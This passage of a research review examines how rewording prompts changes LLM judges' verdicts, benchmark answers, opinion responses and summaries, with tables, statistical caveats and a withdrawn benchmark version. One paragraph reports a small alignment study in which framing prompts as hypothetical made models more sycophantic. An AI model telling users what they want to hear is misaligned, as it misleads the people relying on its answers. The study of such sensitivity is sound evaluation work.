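If a judge already disagrees with itself on identical prompts, it has less agreement left to lose. The effect follows from a formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues give for the expected difference on an item:

expected difference = −½ Σ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the probabilities of a label under the two wordings, and the sum covers all the labels. With only YES and NO, this is minus the square of the change in the probability of YES. The next table applies it to the close late-fee case from the first section, where rewording shifted the log-odds by 0.1 toward NO:

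| Decoding | Probability of YES under each wording | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 52% and 49.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.0006 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 69% and 45% | 0.48 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Greedy | 100% and 0% | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Every row uses the same model and the same two wordings. Only the randomness changes, and it raises the measured effect from almost nothing to the maximum.

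For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a result if agreement on repeats is below 0.90. They set this floor after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. Of 98 combinations of judge and task with a result, 11 fell below the floor, including DeepSeek V4 Flash on coherence. The floor could bias the average loss because it selects judges by repeat agreement, which is one of the two rates used to calculate that loss. Without the floor, the average loss falls from 0.181 to 0.158 on coherence and rises from 0.034 to 0.039 on relevance, but the overall conclusions stay the same.

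The system around a judge can have the same effect as a higher temperature. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku through an agent harness, which is software that manages a model's work on longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement on repeats fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The loss, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though Haiku's ratings had become less stable on both measures. A test through a model's direct interface may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves inside a company's own software.

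### The withdrawn first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after reviewers examined it. Under one of its factuality instructions, the judge had to say whether a response contained errors, so NO meant that the response was accurate. Under the others, YES meant accurate. A judge that followed both kinds of instruction correctly and assessed the response consistently would answer YES to one and NO to the other, which the benchmark would record as a flip. The rate of these flips was almost the same for every judge, which suggested a fault in the test.

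The first version also put the correct candidate first in every comparison of two texts, so a judge that always answered "A" would have looked perfectly accurate and consistent. The current version shows each pair in both orders, so that judge would be right only half the time. The first version had just 75 items, which the researchers had written into the code but described as coming from published benchmarks.

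The rebuilt version also had faults before release. At one point, the pair of instructions assigned to a factuality item revealed whether the statement was true. Bellibatlu and colleagues found such problems by checking how well a simple rule that ignores the text's meaning could score. A remaining weakness is that no independent person or model has checked that the instructions in each of the 40 pairs ask for the same judgment, but the instructions are short and public, so readers can compare them.

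### What counts as independent evidence

Averaged over the judges above the floor, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Judges | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02 after grouping by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | No, narrowly |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | No |

The threshold is 0.02 because a threshold of zero would be too easy to pass. By the formula above, the expected difference is negative whenever two wordings lead to even slightly different probabilities, so with enough data almost any rewording would show a loss. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice, but only after seeing the first judge's results. At a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass.

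Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks arises because coherence is rated on a five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the average loss on coherence to 0.074, which is still the largest of the four but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty for each judge. For a task with 250 items, the software draws 250 items at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw takes an item together with all its answers, including both orders of the candidates. Answers to the same item tend to be similar, so drawing them separately would treat them as unrelated evidence and make the interval too narrow.

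Items can also be related to one another. The 250 relevance items, for example, come from only 50 topics. Drawing whole topics or source documents instead of items barely changed the average intervals in JudgeSense, but this needs checking in each new test. A bank whose 1,000 test complaints all come from 40 original letters has much less evidence than 1,000 unrelated complaints would provide.

Models from the same vendor are also related. They often share training data and methods, so one weakness can appear in all of them. The 25 judges come from eight vendors, and seven of the judges are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. As a hypothetical example, if the results of seven related judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75, independent judges.

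Judges from the same vendor may not be independent, and grouping them by vendor accounts for this when calculating the uncertainty of the average. Treating all the judges as independent would have made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times too small, and all four tasks would have passed the 0.02 threshold. An earlier version of the work tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task affected stability more than the choice of judge did. With 25 judges, the two matter about equally, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the claim.

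### Wording effects in alignment tests

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as people intend. In mid-2026 a small team spent five days studying how rewording prompts affects these tests. The team tested 14 models for honesty, attempts to persuade and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, from typos to changes in sentiment. The team ran each original prompt 20 times as a baseline and each variation four times.

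The team expected larger models to be less affected and deeper changes to matter more than typos, but the results were noisy and showed no clear trend for either. Rewording prompts changed almost every model's sycophancy score more than repeating them did. On the other two tests, this pattern was weaker but held for most models. The clearest result was that presenting a prompt as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. But a hypothetical question may call for a different answer, so this effect may not be due to wording alone.

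The study was too small to support many firm conclusions. It used only seven original prompts, two each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. With four runs per variation, one changed answer on a pass-or-fail test moves that variation's score by 25 percentage points. If the team had separately tested each of the 1,092 combinations of variation, model and test at the usual 5% level, about 55 would have looked significant by chance.

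In the larger October 2026 check mentioned in the first section, rewording did not reliably change how often models put a living being before an object. For this check, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* compared 262 original and reworded prompts from its benchmark, ProtectionBench, and each of four models answered each version four times. The last column below, calculated from the published intervals, gives the smallest true shift that such a test would detect 80% of the time.

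| Model | Living being first, original | Living being first, reworded | Change in points, with 95% interval | Detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to 0.3) | 5 points |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | 2.1 (−4.8 to 9.1) | 10 points |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to 3.8) | 7 points |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to 9.8) | 23 points |

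Every interval includes zero. The same is true for a second measure, the share of prompts on which a model put the living being first at least once in four runs. The intervals come from resampling 34 families of scenarios, because many prompts differ only in a detail such as the breed of dog.

The researchers reused answers to the original prompts instead of collecting new ones alongside the reworded versions. They also used a different model to classify the written answers to the reworded prompts. Either choice weakens the comparison because it could have created or hidden a small shift.

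### What a null result can show

A null result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. For Jev, the interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so the test provides very little evidence about whether rewording matters. The result for Kimi K3 is more useful because it makes a shift of more than about 6 points unlikely. JudgeSense has the same problem as the Jev test, on a smaller scale. In 36 of its 87 results above the floor, the estimated effect was smaller than the test could reliably detect.

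To show that rewording has little effect, a tester should decide in advance how large a shift would be acceptable, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. None of the four models in the table would pass with a limit of 5 points in either direction, but all except Jev would pass with a limit of 10.

Even a narrow interval around zero applies only to the wordings tested and the quantity measured. ProtectionBench compares overall shares, in which opposite changes can cancel out, while JudgeSense compares answers item by item. Many individual answers in ProtectionBench also change when the same prompt is run again. DeepSeek V4 Pro made both choices at least once in four identical runs on about 35% of the full set of 285 original prompts. A bank using a model like this could find no effect of wording on its overall refund rate and still be unable to reproduce many individual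 decisions.

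## What tests of question answering have found

Three large studies from 2026 measured how rewording affects models' answers to questions, and their main results differ widely. In one, paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while in another, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by almost eight points on average across models. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in what the researchers rewrote and how they scored the answers. The studies also differ in whether they counted changed answers or measured only the change in average accuracy.

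### Stable scores, unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1) and nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. The models gave free-form answers with greedy decoding. Four LLM judges labelled each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, while mathematical answers were marked as correct or incorrect.

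Average accuracy across the wordings stayed close to accuracy on the original questions. The largest change for any model on any benchmark was a 7.3-point drop, for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500. But the labels within an equivalence set often conflicted. The highest rate of conflict was 47.6% of sets, for one model on GSM8K.

On TruthfulQA, rewording changed GPT-4.1's overall accuracy much less than its results on individual questions. The model got 76.3% of 405 questions right in their original wording, and 75.1% when each question was given the most common label (correct, incorrect or not attempted) across its paraphrases. Yet the label changed on 37 questions, or 9.1%. The published rates imply that 18 questions went from right to not right, 13 went the other way, and six switched between incorrect and not attempted. Accuracy reflects only the net loss of five questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, gains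 and losses on TruthfulQA cancelled out exactly, so accuracy did not change, although the label changed on 23.1% of questions.

GPT-4.1's results on all four benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mismatch with the majority | Chance that two wordings get different labels | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 14% | 25.0% |
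| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 10% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 8% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 3% | 84.6% |

The fifth column slightly understates pairwise disagreement, because the formula can draw the same wording twice.

On GSM8K, the original answer almost always matched the majority, but GPT-4.1 got only 70.0% of questions right under every wording. So for many questions, most paraphrases worked but one or two failed. Those paraphrases could have been faulty, or fair but more difficult. When the researchers kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model, it rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain a good part of the instability of strong models on this benchmark, but they don't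 explain the instability of weak models.

The paper's tables are also inconsistent about how often labels conflict. The main table lists conflicting labels in 15.1% of GSM8K sets for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly and only 70.0% correctly under every wording, so at least 24% of sets must contain both right and wrong answers. The true maximum across models may therefore be higher than 47.6%.

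Rewording a question can change the label on a model's answer even when neither wording gets a correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B answered only 1.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but the label on its answer changed for 21.8% of them, nearly always between wrong and not attempted. Scoring answers only as right or wrong can hide changes. On GSM8K, two wordings led Qwen3-0.6B to give different numbers 42% of the time, but one was right and the other wrong only 23% of the time. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.1, at 10% and 8%, because a model that is usually right gives two different wrong answers less often.

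Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding to remove random variation and did not measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports this for three of the same benchmarks. Four models answered about 400 questions in seven wordings each, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often across wordings than across repeats of one wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time across repeats and 17.2% of the time across wordings. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of questions right, so its answers had little room to differ in correctness.

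Even with greedy decoding, repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness 0.2% to 4.9% of the time. Randomness is therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-4.1's 9.1% mismatch rate on TruthfulQA, but it could explain a fair amount of its 3.1% rate on GSM8K.

### Synonyms, grammar and typos

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, with between 270 million and 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero. Each question had one version with synonyms and one with different grammar. The average losses were:

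| Test | Questions | Measure | Loss from synonyms | Loss from grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,858 multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Percentage right | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages | Word overlap, 0 to 100 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| AMEGA | 135 clinical questions with free answers | Score out of 50 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The clinical losses are small even as a share of the scale, at about 2.5% and 1%, but the answers may not have been stable. An LLM judge marked them against 1,337 criteria taken from medical guidelines, so an answer could change a good deal and still meet the same number of criteria.

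Large losses did not always change how the models ranked. Synonyms lowered most models' MMLU scores by a similar amount, 7 to 10 points, so the ranking stayed nearly the same. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98. On SQuAD the losses were smaller, but the models' scores were closer together, and GPT-4.1-nano fell from eighth place to twelfth.

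Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They made 15 kinds of change to the prompts and sorted them into four groups. For each group they report the loss from whichever change did the most damage. The table shows two groups for four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, original prompts | Largest loss from paraphrasing | Largest loss from typos, spacing or missing words |
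|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.9 points | 7.5 points |

The last column comes from six kinds of change and the one before it from three, so the last column had more chances to include a bad result. Some of the changes were also extreme. The typo generator gave every word a 50% chance of an error. Claude lost 6.5 points when another program inserted up to ten spaces after about one character in ten. Few real customers write like that, but a real letter may have several milder faults at once. In a trial with Qwen3-8B, combining two kinds of change usually did more damage than either alone.

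The size of GPT-5's paraphrase loss is uncertain. Resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points, compared with 0 to 1.5 for Claude. GPT-5 was also run with minimal reasoning, so its results are a poor guide to how it performs when it reasons for longer. At that setting, it scored below Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the original prompts.

Romanou and colleagues report that making a single kind of change to prompts altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. That figure covers only the six open models and counts a swap between two adjacent models the same as a complete reshuffle. Adding quotation marks or new lines around the prompt changed the rankings most, with average rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. For the three kinds of paraphrase, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.89. With six models, two separate swaps between adjacent models would give 0.89. Some swaps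 may be random, because each prompt ran only once. The paper's upper bound on the share of variance due to prompts was roughly half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones.

### Why the losses differ

The last two studies both included Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the tests by Kostić and colleagues, synonyms lowered the 70B model's MMLU score by 9.3 points and the 8B model's by 8.1. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrases that changed the vocabulary lowered the 70B model's average score across six benchmarks, including MMLU, by 0.8 points and raised the 8B model's by 2.7. Because the models were the same, the difference in results must come from the tests.

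| | Faghih and colleagues | Kostić and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reworded in paraphrases | Question | Whole item, including answer options and some technical terms | Question |
| Versions per question | Several paraphrases, 8.4 on average for GSM8K | One with synonyms, one with different grammar | Three paraphrases and 12 other changes |
| Form of answer | Free text | Option, phrase from a passage, or free text | Option letter inside a tag |
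| Scoring | LLM judges, or comparison of numbers | Exact match, word overlap, or an LLM judge with criteria | Software that reads the tagged letter |
| Main result | Share of questions with a changed label | Average change in score | Largest average loss in each group of changes |

Rewriting the options and technical terms, as with "Ladder of necessities", is probably the main reason for the large MMLU loss. The grammatical changes left the vocabulary alone and lowered the score by only 1.6 points. On SQuAD, the rewriting model was told to keep the answer phrase unchanged, and synonyms lowered the score only slightly more than grammatical changes did. A direct test would apply the same synonyms to the MMLU questions but keep the original options.

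Models can also lose accuracy when the two wordings are clearly equivalent. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used puzzles about the order of objects, in which "A is in front of B" and "B is behind A" state the same fact. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of the OpenAI models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises in full lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. These puzzles require a model to combine several relations, so rewording may reduce accuracy more than it would on a question that needs one fact.

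Scoring accounts for another part of the differences. When synonyms replaced words in SQuAD, GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points on exact match but only 1.6 on a measure that gives credit for similar meaning, so some of its answers had probably changed form without becoming wrong. A similar problem may affect a GSM8K result from Romanou and colleagues, in which adding characters around the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 20%. They attribute the fall to unstable reasoning, but Faghih and colleagues measured 94.2% for the same model on the original GSM8K questions. The much lower starting accuracy in the Romanou test suggests that its prompt or scoring was already missing correct answers before any characters were added.

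Claude's average loss of 0.4 points may hide changes that cancelled out. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about pathology images, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers. *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes BenchDrift, a method that records which kind of rewording caused each flip in correctness and whether the answer became right or wrong.

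### Questions without a right answer

Work on a complaints desk often requires judgments that can't be checked against an answer key. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested models on questions closer to this kind, using 200 opinion questions on technology, public policy, work and education. Each question had five paraphrases, and five models had to answer Yes, No or Neither at a temperature of zero.

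For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90% of answers matched the most common answer to the same question. If a model answers only Yes or No, its five answers to a question can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so 100%, 80% or 60% of them match the most common answer. An average of 90% therefore means between a quarter and a half of the questions received conflicting answers.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less consistent than the other three models, and the gap looks much wider after correcting for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa between answers to the original and paraphrased prompts was 0.31 for both, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the other three. Each of these two models may have given the same answer to most questions, which would lower kappa even if few answers changed. They agreed with each other on 92.9% of prompts, which is consistent with both usually answering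 Yes. Counts of each model's answers would show whether this was the case.

Only one author checked the paraphrases, and the published example shows how hard it is to judge whether two opinion questions mean the same thing. The original asks whether higher education should come "at no cost to students", while one paraphrase asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees. Someone could reasonably want free tuition but expect students to pay for their own books and housing. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from models correctly answering a different question. The study also did not measure how much answers vary when the same wording is repeated.

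### Does size help?

Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3, which kept the developer and much of the design constant. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter model and the 32-billion-parameter model, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% to 4.1% on GSM8K and from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA. However, the 14-billion version was slightly more stable than the 32-billion version on three of the four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, the smallest model had the lowest mismatch rate, 9.1%, but only because it declined to answer about 90% of the questions.

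Kostić and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU, where larger models lost more points when synonyms replaced words in the prompt. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and points lost was 0.84. On SQuAD and AMEGA the correlation was negative, at −0.47 and −0.67, so larger models tended to lose less. They conclude that the effect of size depends on the task.

The MMLU result has a simpler explanation, however. Guessing at random among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores little more than that has almost nothing to lose. Google's Gemma 3 models show the effect of allowing for this:

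| Model | Original accuracy on MMLU | Points lost to synonyms | Loss as a share of the score above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

The largest model lost more than three times as many points as the smallest, but every model lost about a fifth of its score above chance. The same calculation gives 21% for Llama 3.2 3B and 17% for Llama 3.3 70B. On this measure, size makes little difference to how fragile a model is.

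*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* also used MMLU and found that sensitivity fell steadily with size within each series of models. It measures sensitivity by changes in how parts of the prompt combine inside the model rather than by drops in accuracy, so a model that starts with higher accuracy does not automatically appear more sensitive.

Romanou and colleagues argue against relying on model size for stable answers, because the share of variance they attribute to prompts was similar for large and small open models. That share is weak evidence about size because it depends heavily on accuracy, as the section on rates explains. The raw losses did not consistently shrink with size. Averaged over the four groups of prompt changes, Llama 3.1 lost 11.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.7 at 70 billion, but Qwen3 lost more at 8 billion than at 4 billion.

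Larger models in the same family usually give more consistent answers when a question is reworded, but their answers still vary. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) tested models on paraphrases from a generator built to expose factual errors. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on any single paraphrase, but they still failed on some questions when scored on the worst of several paraphrases.

### Does reasoning help?

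Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Faghih and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with this "thinking" mode off and on. The table shows the mismatch rate without thinking, then with it:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.4% → 2.2% | 5.6% → 2.9% | 6.2% → 2.1% |
| GSM8K | 4.8% → 2.8% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 4.1% → 3.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 15.7% → 8.0% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 13.7% → 9.5% |
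| SimpleQA | 16.3% → 20.2% | 16.3% → 19.2% | 15.0% → 20.5% |

Thinking helped most on competition mathematics and made answers less stable on SimpleQA. This makes sense because a model can work out the answer to a math problem but not an obscure date it never learned. Thinking did not make Qwen3-32B more accurate on SimpleQA, but it raised the share of questions the model declined from 28% to 46%. This left wrong answers and refusals more evenly balanced, so the model could switch between them more often.

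The comparison between answers with and without thinking is less reliable for the factual benchmarks than for mathematics, because the two modes were not scored on the same questions. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-32B was scored on 388 questions without thinking and 275 with it. The researchers accepted a label only if at least three of the four judges agreed, including both OpenAI judges, which may be why so many questions dropped out. If thinking produced more answers that the judges disagreed about, the remaining questions may be easier.

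Romanou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from step-by-step reasoning for Claude Opus 4.5. They tested it with and without reasoning on prompts with typos, missing words or extra spaces. These changes lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. An LLM judge also rated the reasoning as slightly worse after the changes, so the changes may impair the same reasoning that could have corrected for them.

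*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limit for GPT-4o. On 100 GSM8K questions, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in some of the words lowered it to 70%. Both results concern damaged text, so they do not contradict the Qwen3 results on clean paraphrases.

*The Brittle Compass* (2026) found that reasoning models were less consistent than others in an analysis of Slovak media. On the task of extracting locations, the lowest score was 0.49 among reasoning models and 0.77 among the others. The paper makes the same claim about a second task, judging whether a text was relevant to a theme, but its figures show a range of 0.20 for reasoning models and 0.36 for the others, which suggests that the reasoning models were more consistent. The opinion study is also inconclusive. DeepSeek Reasoner was among the most consistent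 models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the study does not class as a reasoning model, was about as consistent.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models tested in the three main studies. GPT-5, one of the most recent of these, dates from August 2025. By November 2026, benchmarks such as *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A bank therefore can't tell from the rates above how often a current model would change its answer.

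Two tests in the previous section included more recent models, but on different tasks. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* ran its models at their lowest thinking setting and found no reliable effect of rewording on their overall choices. JudgeSense found that rewording reduced agreement.

Rewording a question should change a more accurate model's answer from right to wrong, or the reverse, less often on questions like those in GSM8K, because a model that is nearly always right gives few wrong answers under any wording. Higher accuracy is less reassuring for a late-fee complaint that could reasonably be decided either way, so a bank that upgrades its model would have to measure the inconsistency rate again on its own cases.

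## What tests of summarisation and document extraction have found

Tests of question answering compare a letter, a number or a short phrase. Summaries are harder to compare because two good ones may share few words, and two nearly identical ones may differ on the one fact that matters. Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarise a patient's record, and the model writes: "Patient admitted with pneumonia, treated with azithromycin for five days and discharged home. Allergic to penicillin. Follow up with family doctor in two weeks."

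The table compares this with three summaries the model might write from a reworded prompt. Word overlap here is the word-level F1 described in the section on comparing answers.

| Other summary | Word overlap with the first | Facts it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The same text without "Allergic to penicillin" | 0.93 | 4 of 5 |
| The same text with "Not allergic to penicillin" | 0.98 | 4 of 5, and it contradicts the other |
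| "Penicillin allergy. Hospitalised for pneumonia; sent home after a 5-day course of azithromycin. GP review in a fortnight." | 0.29 | 5 of 5 |

Of the three summaries, the only safe one scores by far the lowest. The omission would be even harder to detect in a longer text, since dropping three words from a 200-word summary gives an overlap of 0.99.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite their own audit of 565 notes that three commercial products wrote from medical consultations. At least 31% of the notes contained a verified failure, and the largest group involved missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

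### Three ways to compare summaries

ROUGE is the usual family of word-overlap scores. ROUGE-1, used in the table, counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Low scores are normal, and in *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) the averaged overlap between models' summaries and human ones stayed below 0.55.

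Another method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. For several summaries of one document, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, average it over every pair:

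semantic consistency = Σ cos(summary i, summary j) / number of pairs

BERTScore applies the same idea to individual words, so "fortnight" gets credit for matching "two weeks". But losing a fact may barely change the score. Bhatnagar and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, summarise one news article 100 times with the same prompt. The summaries' BERTScores against a human summary differed by at most 0.09. Their scores on AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports a summary, differed by as much as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. AlignScore is a model and makes mistakes, so the summaries may have varied less than these scores suggest.

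The same experiment shows why a test of reworded summary prompts should also repeat the original prompt unchanged. On that article, the average similarity between two summaries from the identical prompt was 0.82 for Gemma and 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B. Without those repeats, a tester who reworded the prompt and found a similarity of 0.66 could not tell whether the wording had any effect. Both models were small and ran at their default settings, and larger ones may vary less.

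The most informative method is to list the facts in each of two summaries and check which appear in both. A tester then has to decide whether a missing fact is an error. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a source sentence as an omission if it is important and the summary does not cover it. *OmitEHR* (2026) uses the same two criteria, and learns what is important from the sentences clinicians chose to include in past summaries.

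Judging which details are important is harder. When Bedi and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, 9% of the source sentences in radiology reports counted as important but missing from the summaries, compared with 61% in one hospital's discharge records. The discharge summaries were a tenth as long as their sources, so the 61% probably reflects a broad standard of importance as much as any failure by the model. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more than chance (kappa 0.18). A different pair of models, given a written rubric, agreed more closely (kappa 0.66).

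Faithfulness scores don't solve this problem, because they measure whether the source supports what a summary says. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as faithful even if it omits details. The summary without the penicillin allergy would get full marks.

LLM judges also tend to miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the intact one when a fact had been added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing (0.5 is chance). Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with an omission. The wording of the judge's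 instruction can matter too, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* includes several prompts for rating a summary's factual consistency.

### Rewording the source document

A summary can change because someone reworded the document or because someone reworded the instruction.

Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, tested the wording of the document. They reworded only the sentences that mattered most to a good summary:

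1. They took an article that came with a human-written summary.
2. For each sentence of that summary, software found the article sentence with the most similar vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words.
3. Llama 2 13B paraphrased those article sentences and left the rest of the article alone.
4. Each model summarised both versions, and the researchers scored both summaries against the human one.

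The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Dolly v2 7B, all long since replaced. On a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles, ROUGE-2 scores fell by between 21% and 32% relative to their original values, depending on the model. On another news dataset they fell by between 19% and 50%. There were exceptions, such as GPT-3.5's 13% rise on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

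The loss of content is smaller than those falls suggest. The human summaries often reuse words from the original articles, so a model's summary that copies from a paraphrased article will share fewer words with them even if it includes the same facts. BERTScore, which allows for synonyms, changed by less than 1% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on all four datasets. It fell by up to 19% for Dolly, the weakest model.

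Askari and colleagues also matched each sentence of the models' summaries to the article sentence it seemed to come from. After the paraphrasing, the models drew on different parts of the article, although Mistral's selection changed less than the others'. This is more relevant to a complaints desk, because a summary that draws on different sentences may leave out the date of payment. But the matching again relied on shared vocabulary, which the paraphrasing had changed, and the main results do not show how much the selection would have differed between two summaries of the same unchanged article.

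Twenty-two students then compared the human summary and the model's summaries of the original and paraphrased articles. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, they rated the human summaries best in four, the summaries of original articles in three and the summaries of paraphrased articles in one. This is weak evidence that paraphrasing made the summaries worse, because a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur about 63% of the time if raters had no real preference between the two kinds of model summary.

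Little later work tests this directly. The closest is *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), in which models rewrote patients' accounts of their illness as short clinical descriptions. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts when the account was already in a clinical voice, but 84% and 81% when it was in two more personal voices. The personal accounts were also longer, averaging 261 and 301 words, and the models cut them to about 170, so some of the loss may come from compression rather than the patients' choice of words. A customer's long story about a late fee could lose facts for either reason.

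### Rewording the instruction

Two tests from 2026 changed the summarisation prompt and kept the documents fixed. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on 850 EU legal documents with three prompts. The generic prompt was one short sentence. The standard prompt added a role and a statement that the text was a law. The most specific prompt asked for four named sections, modelled on the official summaries used as the reference.

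The generic prompt appears in the paper as "Translate the following text", presumably a misprint for "Summarise", since the models scored almost as well with it as with the other prompts. The overall score averages two embedding measures and a judge's rating of factual correctness. It was 0.673 for the generic prompt, 0.681 for the standard one and 0.694 for the most specific. The median model's scores with its best and worst prompts differed by 0.034, or 14% of the gap between the best and worst models.

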